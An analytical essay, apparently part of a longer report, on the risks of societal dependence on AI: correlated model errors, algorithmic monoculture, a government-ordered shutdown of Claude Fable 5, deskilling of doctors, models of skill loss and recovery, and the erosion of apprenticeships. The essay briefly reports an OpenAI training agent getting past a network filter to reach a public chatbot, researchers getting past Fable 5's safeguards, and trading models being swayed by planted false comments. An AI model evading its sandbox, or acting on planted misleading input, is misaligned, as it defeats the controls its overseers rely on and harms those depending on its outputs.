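Switching to another company's model is little use if that model makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when their makers and designs differed.

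*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in financial decisions. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The remaining behaviour was more alike in pairs of more capable models, and capability explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

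That last result differs from what Kim and colleagues found, and seven models may be too few to settle it. The 21 pairs also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably make the link with capability look more certain than it is.

Ross and colleagues also calculate how much variety among models can help. If N models each have leftover behaviour with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

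(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second part, the floor ρσ², does not. The measured value of σ² is 0.021, and the measured floor is 0.010. The table below is calculated from those two figures.

| Number of models averaged | Variance if the models were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
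| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.010 |

Adding a second model gives about half the benefit it would if the two were independent, and adding models beyond the eighth gives almost no further benefit.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market to see whether this mattered. Copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random, while the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. The more random traders they replaced with AI, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The models' agreement was useful here because they agreed on something accurate.

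In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average pricing error now rose as AI traders took over, reaching five to seven times the baseline. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction without the false comments, but with them only 68 per cent of orders from Google's Gemini did so, 54 per cent from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and 42 per cent from Claude Sonnet, the more capable of the two Claude models.

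The comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow bad advice. Each simulated market also used copies of a single model, so it is unclear whether a mix of different models would have resisted better. Ross and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown the same effect in other fields.

Models that make similar mistakes pose a different problem from an outage for a society that might have to take work back from AI. The models keep running, and a bank or hospital that consults two of them to be safe may get the same wrong answer from both. Once people discovered this, they would have reason to doubt the whole technology.

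### Why firms might all choose the same model

Firms may share a model even if they would do better overall with separate ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that hire in turn from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human assessors or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm has to take the algorithm's next choice instead of getting the independent opinion it would have if both used people.

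Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one firm after the other, and a ranking becomes half as likely for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If the firms share one ranking, the best candidate is not hired 14.3 per cent of the time. If they use separate rankings of the same accuracy, this falls to 11.6 per cent, because the second ranking does not always repeat the first one's mistake.

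Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each of two competing firms will choose whatever its rival does, even though the two together would hire better people if neither used it. A firm that keeps its human assessors loses good candidates to a rival with a more accurate ranking, so it adopts the algorithm too, and the firms lose the benefit of independent assessments. The proof requires that a more accurate rival leave a weaker pool behind, and that an independent first choice be better on average than the second choice on a shared list. The algorithm must also be only modestly more accurate than people, because both firms would do better sharing a nearly perfect ranking than relying on human assessors.

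The firms in this result lose even though the algorithm works as intended. The result is therefore only indirectly relevant to the premise, because it gives a reason why firms might not diversify on their own.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) criticize the wider worry, mainly discussing the objection that a shared hiring algorithm would shut some people out of every job. They reply that if firms hire in turn, the runner-up at one may get the job at the next. With a fixed number of jobs, the number of algorithms may affect who goes without work, but not how many people do. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias against one group would exclude everyone in it, whereas separate algorithms might not. But separate algorithms can also exclude a group even if none of them ranks it last. The philosophers and computer scientists who raised the objection had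 mostly assumed that more algorithms would leave fewer people out.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of independent opinions. Many algorithms together can draw on more information than a single algorithm of equal quality, and are more likely to try out unfamiliar candidates. They propose combining the different algorithms into one, which can do at least as well as using them separately, though they aren't sure this is practical. Figures from Ross and colleagues suggest the benefit would be limited if the algorithms were all capable language models.

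Their argument about exclusion assumes a fixed number of jobs, so it does not apply to an outage, which reduces the amount of work that gets done. They mention crop failure, the usual comparison for a single shared weakness, only to warn against being persuaded by a quick analogy. Combining algorithms would not help much in an outage if they all ran in one data centre.

### What happened when Claude Fable 5 disappeared

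Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that kept calling the model and lost access at 9:59 that evening. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

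The government had acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the government's reason for withdrawing Fable 5 applied equally to most of the models that could have replaced it.

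The interruption was abrupt but a mild test, because Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anybody could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. There is little direct evidence of what users did in those 18 days. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, launched an open model the day after the shutdown. The law firm Steptoe similarly advised its clients in *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* not to let anything critical depend on one model.

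In transactions by 70,000 American firms from later in the summer, the payments company Ramp found that Fable 5 had levelled off at 11 per cent of spending on Anthropic's tools, according to 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*. Firms kept the best model for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to older Anthropic models or to open models from China. They did this to save money, but it suggests that much of their work does not need the newest model.

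*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. That is true of worldwide access, but Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in Italy for about a month in 2023. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied Italian software developers during that ban and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output. Less experienced developers did slightly better. Few developers could have delegated much of their work to AI within months of ChatGPT's release, so a ban today might have a larger effect.

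OpenAI's pause in September 2026 seems to have affected only its own work. After an agent in a training run got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could have covered agents that customers used. But when the pause ended after 11 days, OpenAI said it was resuming training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, but no customer had relied on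 that model.

### Replacing a model that fails

These episodes suggest that one model's failure would not stop AI everywhere. Its users could switch to a rival company's model, an earlier version, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No company or government can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If last spring's best model could do a firm's work, an open-weight model could probably do it now.

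Some products already have a backup model built in. When Fable 5 returned, its new safety filter passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and users received a notice of the switch. Few people would call that a service failure.

Switching providers is harder if many users move at once. If a company with 30 per cent of all AI use stopped, its rivals would need about 43 per cent more capacity (30/70) to serve everybody. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reported that demand for a single new model had strained OpenAI's systems, although the company had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023. Rivals would presumably serve existing customers first, or charge more, and a hospital could have to compete with film studios and advertisers for what was left. Governments could ration computing, as they ration fuel in wartime, if they knew which uses mattered most.

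Older versions of a model don't help if the objection is to the company that makes it. In February 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", after which the department and its partners could no longer use any Anthropic products. A firm could switch to an open-weight model, but it would still need chips and electricity, and if it had never run one, it would need time to connect the model to its data and test it.

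Somebody also has to judge whether the replacement model does the job properly, and the more deeply a firm has delegated its work, the less able it is to do this. AccComp's accountants could not list the features their new system needed. A firm in that position could switch models in an afternoon and not notice for months that the new one treated some cases differently.

### Losing trust in AI as a whole

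Switching to a rival or open model would not help if people had stopped trusting AI in general. They might lose that trust after a disaster that seemed to result from how all such systems work. They might also lose it if investigators could not tell which systems were safe, since a government would then have no basis for allowing one model and banning another. Because models tend to make similar errors, a serious mistake by one is some evidence that others could make it too, which makes a general loss of trust more likely.

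One failure can lead to the shutdown of a whole industry, as happened with nuclear power in Japan. The tsunami of March 2011 wrecked one power station, Fukushima Daiichi, but by May 2012 no reactor in the country was running. Operators had shut the others down for routine inspections, and local and national authorities were slow to let them restart. The reactors were in different places and came from different makers, and most had suffered no damage. Japan made up the shortfall by burning more imported gas, coal and oil in power stations it had kept. A society that had delegated much of its work to AI and kept no other way to do it would have no such alternative.

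After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and planned to close the rest, while France kept its own running. Governments competing over AI would have even stronger reasons to react differently. An American ban, for example, would give Chinese developers new customers, as the Fable 5 order seemed to do. Distrust could stop AI in one country fairly quickly, but stopping it everywhere would take either a disaster that frightened rival governments equally or an agreement between them.

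## Whether people who stopped doing a task can take it up again

AccComp's accountants relearned their task, but nobody tested their skills before or after. The best measurements so far of how AI affects an existing skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

### Doctors with the software switched off

Some growths in the colon, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared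 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. Given the small samples, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before.

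The patients in the later group were also slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The clinics were busier too, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with and without AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so haste or tiredness could explain part of the fall.

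If AI did cause it, the doctors may have changed their habits without forgetting anything. Zhou describes an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running. A doctor who has started waiting for the software's marks might fairly quickly go back to searching the whole picture.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

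| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two were about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI.

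Other explanations are less encouraging. The experienced Norwegians found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The others were still learning, and improvement over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Two of them performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues raise a similar objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its result reassuring.

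In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found direct evidence of lost unaided skill in only one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal. Sánchez selected the studies without a second reviewer and did not aim to include every one. All the doctors in these studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves and used AI only to help spot growths. Nobody has measured what happens to people who hand over a whole task for ten years, so the claims about permanent loss rest on mathematical models.

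### Copying a successful colleague

In Lambiotte's model, each person works either with AI or without it. Everyone has a skill, s, between 0 and 1. Work without AI earns s, and work with AI earns b, which is the same for an expert and a beginner. Cheaper or better AI means a higher b. In the simplest version, people learn and forget at the same speed, λ:

- Without AI, skill grows: ds/dt = λ(1 − s).
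- With AI, skill decays: ds/dt = −λs.

From time to time each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person copies them with probability

½ + (β/2) × (colleague's earnings − own earnings).

Lambiotte sets β at 0.8, so a person copies a colleague who earns 0.6 more 74 per cent of the time, and one who earns 0.6 less 26 per cent of the time. People see what the colleague earns but don't work out what they would earn by doing the same. Somebody who has used AI for years may therefore copy an expert who works without it and then discover that they can no longer do the job.

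These rules determine how the share of people using AI, x, changes:

dx/dt = k × x(1 − x)(b − m)

Here k reflects how often people reconsider and how strongly they respond to earnings, and m is the average skill of people who still work without AI. AI use spreads when b is greater than m and shrinks when b is smaller.

Suppose that b is 0.6. If everybody is an expert, the first person to try AI earns 0.6 while the others earn 1, so AI use dies out. If everybody depends on AI, the first person to give it up has no skill and earns nothing at first, while the others earn 0.6. Lambiotte assumes for illustration that people reconsider about once a week. It would then take between four and five weeks of practice to do as well as the AI, and Lambiotte's formula implies that only about 6 per cent of those who gave it up would last that long, while the rest would go back to AI. Both situations are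 therefore stable, even though everyone would earn more if all were experts.

With these settings, both are stable when b is between 0.32 and 1. If people relearn twice as fast, the lower limit rises to 0.49, so a population can return to unaided work even when the AI is fairly good. The speed of forgetting affects neither limit, because a person who has lost all their skill starts again from zero however quickly they lost it. Lambiotte suggests that training people who give up AI could make a return possible where it otherwise would not be.

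### Who still has the skill

Between those limits, the outcome depends on who has the skill. Imagine two populations of 1,000 people, with b at 0.6, in which everyone is either an expert or has no skill.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 700 | 700 |
| Experts among the 300 non-users | 300 | 100 |
| Experts among the 700 users | 300 | 500 |
| Average skill | 0.6 | 0.6 |
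| Outcome | Everyone gives up AI | Everyone uses AI |

The outcomes follow from a dividing line that Lambiotte fitted to simulations, roughly p = 1.13 − 0.80q, where p is the share of non-users who are experts and q is the share of users who are experts. In population A, q is 0.43, so the line is at 0.79, and p is well above it at 1. In population B, q is 0.71, so the line is at 0.56, and p is below it at 0.33.

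In population A, every non-user earns 1. In population B, two out of three non-users earn nothing, so AI looks better by comparison and more people adopt it. Meanwhile, the 500 experts among the users are losing their skill. Their skill still helps a little, because those who give up AI early bring back whatever they have left, but a non-user's skill counts about three times as much.

This is a formal version of the question about reservoirs. Both populations have 600 experts, but they differ in how many of those experts still work without AI. These experts have a smaller role in the model than they would in a real reservoir, because they set an example but teach nobody, and anyone who copies them has to relearn alone. The model could represent teachers only as faster relearning.

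### A few months of cheap AI

Lambiotte also tested what happens if AI becomes very attractive for a while, for example because its makers cut the price. In these simulations, people occasionally choose a way of working at random, so there are always a few users and a few non-users to copy. The benefit b starts at 0.6, where most people work without AI, temporarily rises to 1.2, and then returns to 0.6.

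When AI was cheap for 15 weeks, all the simulated populations went back to working as they had before. At 16 weeks, 30 per cent of them stayed on AI, and at 17 weeks all of them did. By then most people had lost too much skill for unaided work to look worthwhile when AI returned to its old price. If people forgot four times more slowly, AI had to be cheap for about 37 weeks before populations stayed on it.

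A slow rise and fall in b also produces hysteresis. More than half the population uses AI once b rises past 0.86, but use does not drop below half until b falls to 0.45.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about investors. In their model, financial firms that adopt AI keep using it after the conditions that led them to adopt it have passed, because human judgement has deteriorated. They prove that this hysteresis does not occur in a broad class of simpler models in which human judgement stays equally accurate. They use the reported holdings of American investment managers, so they cannot tell whether anyone's judgement got worse.

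Lambiotte's result weakens if AI helps experts more than beginners. In one version, skill adds 40 per cent as much to AI-assisted work as to unaided work, and the range of b in which the outcome depends on the past shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05. The drawback is that experts would adopt such a tool sooner. This dependence on the past, called hysteresis, can also disappear if AI-assisted work loses enough value as more people produce it and it all looks alike.

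### When it takes skill to regain skill

In Lambiotte's model, anybody can relearn from nothing, and those with the least skill improve fastest. If the AI disappeared and everybody had to practise, the whole population would return to 90 per cent of full skill in under 12 weeks on the same illustrative timescale. People stay dependent in this model because AI remains available and they keep choosing it.

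*The enrichment paradox* makes the opposite assumption about learning. Its two equations describe human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate, D, both between 0 and 1. If everyone delegates to the same extent, they are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they learn faster the more they already know. The small number ε lets someone with no skill left start again, and α is the speed of learning. The last term is forgetting, which happens at speed β and grows with delegation. In the second equation, K is the AI's ability compared with a human expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others are delegating (δ). As their skill, H, falls, the gap between K and H widens, so they delegate still more.

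The paper simulated 100 people with different levels of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply, though other settings move it between about 0.82 and 0.92. The equations alone would keep a fully skilled population skilled at any K below 1. Capability collapses earlier in the simulation because random variation pushes some people into dependence, and social pressure then draws in others.

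To relate K to real systems, the paper divides their scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If K were really that high, people should have been delegating heavily, but in surveys from early 2026 most firms using AI had applied it to only a few functions. The paper treats these ratios as upper limits, and they are probably a poor guide to how much work people will hand over.

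### How long the way back would be

The paper's recovery times of 28.0 and 77.8 units follow from its first equation. With D at zero, meaning that the AI has gone and people do all the work, the time it takes to climb from capability H₀ to H₁ is

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))] / (α(1 + ε))

With the paper's learning speed of 0.05, capability takes 27.9 units to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 when ε is 0.25, and 77.7 units when ε is 0.01. These results almost exactly match the published figures, which therefore seem to describe recovery to half of full capability.

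The paper's equations don't support its claim elsewhere that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. With the paper's standard forgetting speed of 0.03, the skill of people who delegate everything takes about 146 units of time to fall from 0.8 to 0.01. With ε at 0.01, it then takes about 105 units to climb back to 0.8. If the fall lasted a decade, the return would take about seven years. The longer estimate seems to come from assuming that people would relearn at their slow initial speed throughout, but in the model they speed up as their skill returns.

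Seven years would still be a very long time for a hospital or a power grid to wait. Recovery also takes longer when less skill remains, but the increase is gradual. Dividing both the remaining capability and ε by ten adds about 47 units. The loss is permanent only if capability and ε are both zero, or if people keep delegating.

### One task in five

The paper also simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of their work without AI. K was 0.90, and everyone started with a capability of about 0.8.

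| Share of work done by hand under the rule | Capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the paper's table, people under a 20 per cent rule end with less than a third of full capability, although the paper says the rule preserves most of it. They need a 40 per cent rule to keep half. Unreliable AI has a similar effect because it forces people to practise. Capability ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

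Instead of 100 people each doing a fifth of their work by hand, 20 could do all of theirs by hand while the other 80 followed no rule. If those 20 kept full skill and the skill of the rest fell to 0.159, the average would be about 0.33, roughly the same as under the 20 per cent rule. But the group would have 20 experts who did not use AI, and in Lambiotte's model such people do the most to bring others back. This rough calculation suggests that a dedicated reserve would work better than a little practice for everyone, provided that the 20 can resist the pressure to delegate.

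### What the equations leave out

*The enrichment paradox* sets its forgetting speeds from four studies, including the Polish one, rather than by fitting the model to data. It takes a single measurement of decline from each study and chooses the speed that reproduces it, which would be possible with any such curve. Some of the measurements are also doubtful as evidence of forgetting. Students who had used GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in an unaided exam than those who had not, but they may have learned less in the first place. The paper also treats a 38 per cent failure rate on a test of pilots as if every pilot had lost 38 per cent of their skill.

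A larger test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation. The model fitted the scores well with only three adjustable numbers. But no country gave up the internet, so the scores can't be used to test what the model predicts about recovery. Changes in teaching or the pandemic could also explain some of the declines. The paper says that the evidence supports its forgetting speeds but not its threshold or its claims about recovery.

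In both models, skill falls towards zero for as long as people delegate, but human memory often lasts better than that. In a 1984 study that the paper cites, Harry Bahrick found that people forgot a good deal of their school Spanish in the first few years and then kept much of the rest for decades. Some skills also last better than others. The paper reports that airline pilots who had relied on automation still flew well by hand but had lost some of the mental skills that go with flying.

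Extending the Norwegian design would help settle the question. Researchers could take AI away from people who had delegated a task to it for several years and test them every few weeks. If Lambiotte's learning equation is right, those who had lost the most skill would improve fastest at the start, but if *The enrichment paradox* is right, they would barely improve at first. In that case, a society taking its work back would need the most help in those early months.

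## Whether anyone would be left to teach

Much of the help people need while relearning a task has to come from teachers. Transmission capacity means the teachers, apprenticeships and junior jobs through which a skill passes to new people. A country that has lost its accountants can rebuild accounting if somebody still knows how to teach it. If it has also lost its transmission capacity, it must restore that first, and it may have nobody to train the teachers.

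Schools and universities teach general subjects such as reading, mathematics and the principles of law. People learn much of the rest of their skills at work, by doing simple tasks beside somebody who knows the job. In schools, AI tutors pupils and assists teachers. At work, it takes over the simple tasks, which were often the reason for hiring a beginner.

Teaching is also unusually well connected to the rest of the economy, by one measure. Prier, Strong and Welburn (2023), in *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, estimated how much economic activity depends on each of the functions the US government lists as vital. Educating and training came fourth, at $1.64 for every dollar of output, behind pipelines, capital markets and broadcasting. The ranking is fragile. The figure comes from a single industry category, although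 the official definition of the function includes apprenticeships and on-the-job training, which happen in every industry. Another table in the paper, which traces the links between 33 groups of functions, gives education a score of only 1.13 and ranks it 28th. Both figures describe payments in ordinary times, so neither measures how much a country would need its teachers while it was rebuilding.

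### How beginners pay for their training

Junior jobs reduce employers' risk of paying to train workers who then leave for a rival, because beginners do useful work while they learn. *The AI Becker problem*, an article by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The firm recovers the cost of training before the lawyer can leave. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses that income.

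Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when apprenticeships survive AI. They divide the value of a fully trained graduate who uses AI by what the AI produces on its own. If the result is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make employers give up apprenticeships.

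The number e also appears in a simpler model of apprenticeship that the two economists published in 2017. A master teaches gradually, because an apprentice who already knew everything would leave. Suppose that a graduate produces 100 a year, that the interest rate is r, and that t years of training remain. The apprentice will stay only if the prospect of earning 100 in t years' time is worth at least as much as leaving now with the skill already learned. The most the master can safely have taught by then is enough to produce

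X = 100 × e^(−rt).

The master keeps whatever the apprentice produces. Over a training period of T years, that output is worth 100 × T × e^(−rT) in today's money. This value is highest when T = 1/r, so under the arrangement that is best for the master, the apprentice starts out able to produce 100/e, or about 37.

If AI can produce 25 at almost no cost, the bargain is unaffected, because the apprentice is better than the AI from the first day. If AI can produce 50, the master can profit only from teaching the part above 50, and by the same reasoning training would be about 30 per cent shorter. The model assumes that the master hands over the first portion of skill all at once. In a real job that might take years, during which the beginner would be less useful than the AI and somebody would have to pay for the teaching.

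AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives employers more reason to train beginners. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, Rayo calls the outcome "a race between the two". The revised *Training in the Age of AI* keeps the same threshold but compares the graduate with a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. Either version of the ratio would be hard to measure in a real occupation.

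### Whom beginners learn from

Beginners could all keep their jobs and still learn less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people are novices first and experts later. In the June 2026 revision, each working expert runs one project of routine tasks. Machines do some and novices do the rest, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

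In the paper's illustration, a project needs 2.7 units of routine work. Machines do 1 unit, so each expert takes on 1.7 novices. Because every working expert trains more than one successor, the best experts' methods spread and the least skilled experts drop out. Output grows each period by a factor of 1.7^0.5, or about 1.30, where the 0.5 reflects how unequal experts' skills are. A period is about ten years, judging by the discount rate. Machines are twice as productive as novices. If they then take over another half unit, each expert needs only 1.2 novices and the growth factor falls to about 1.10. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, compares output with what it would have been without the extra automation.

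| Periods after the extra automation | Output (1 = no extra automation) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

No novice becomes unemployed in this example, but the best experts take fewer of them. The others train with less skilled experts and later become less skilled teachers themselves. Novices would pay the best experts for a place, but they have no money, and nobody will lend to them because a lender can't repossess a skill. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, which gives the best experts too little reason to keep the places open.

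The society in this example still has plenty of teachers, though they know less than they otherwise would. Some beginners would have no mentor only if each expert needed fewer than one novice, and long-run growth would then collapse.

The September 2025 version estimated the effect on the United States. It gave the yearly loss of growth in output per person, in percentage points, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

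Here g is normal growth (2 per cent), a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on know-how (65 per cent), θ is the inequality of skill (0.5), and T is the length of a career stage (20 years). Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent would lower it by 0.35. At 30 per cent, a one-off gain of 7 per cent from AI would be gone within 20 years, and output in 2100 would be about 14 per cent lower than without AI.

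Ide said the exercise was neither a formal calibration nor a forecast, and left out any help AI might give with new ideas. The estimates no longer appear in the abstract, introduction or conclusion of the 2026 revision. Even the larger loss would only slow growth from 2 per cent to about 1.65 per cent, and Americans in 2100 would still be more than three times as rich as they are now. The estimate therefore concerns a gradual loss of potential, and is little help in judging how a country would cope if the AI stopped.

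The model also allows for better outcomes. If machines need much less supervision than novices do, an expert may be able to run more projects at once and take on more novices in total. A technology that creates new work for beginners also spreads skill faster, and automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Some evidence supports the assumption that people learn from those they work beside. Emanuel and colleagues, whom Ide cites, found that younger engineers at a large company received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat in the same place as experienced colleagues.

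### Training that stops before the AI arrives

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for giving up on human skills before AI can replace them. The benefits of training come over decades, so just expecting AI to replace a skill can make training in it look worthless today.

The decision to train for a profession is sensitive to the chance that AI will take it over. Suppose that training costs 1 unit a year for six years and then brings in an extra 0.5 units a year for 30 years. Without AI, a student spends 6 units to gain 15. Now suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that AI takes over the profession for good, and that a student still in training then stops paying. The expected cost is 5.3 and the expected gain 5.8, so the gain barely exceeds the cost. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, the expected cost is 4.7 and the expected gain only 2.5.

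If a profession had a 10 per cent chance each year of no longer needing people, hardly anyone would enter it. Yet there would be a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that it still needed people ten years later. If students avoided many professions for this reason, some of those professions would turn out to need workers whom nobody had trained.

Firms in a World Economic Forum survey cited by Ide already expected the share of tasks done by people alone to fall from 47 to 33 per cent by 2030. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could soon eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. A student who believed him might reasonably choose a career outside office work.

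Employers can also disinvest because they misjudge what AI has already replaced. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a conceptual essay without new data, argues that managers see plausible output from AI and conclude that they no longer need the people who understand the work, so they hire fewer beginners. It cites a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a good deal since then, but the trial is relevant here because the programmers misjudged the tools' effect on their own work.

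Scarcity should correct some of these mistakes. If too few people train as electricians, electricians' pay will rise and more people will want to train. But the correction takes at least as long as the training, and it needs enough working electricians to teach the newcomers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that employers are already cutting junior jobs comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use American payroll records. In 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, and a later version put the figure at 16 per cent. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment in this group 19 per cent below that of its peers. The earlier versions found no similar fall among older workers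 in the same occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at firms instead of occupations, and found that those adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent compared with firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. If both results are right, employers are keeping the people who could teach but hiring fewer people to learn from them.

Other studies have had different results. Johnston and Makridis, cited by Ide, found that younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their data may be too coarse. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab reported that the mix of jobs in the United States had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it had when earlier computer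 technologies arrived.

The timing also makes it harder to blame AI. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year that ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Firms short of money tend to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that hit a whole company but not for those that mostly hit its junior programmers. According to AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die*, which discusses an earlier version, the study also leaves out nearly 30 per cent of workers because they have no recorded job title.

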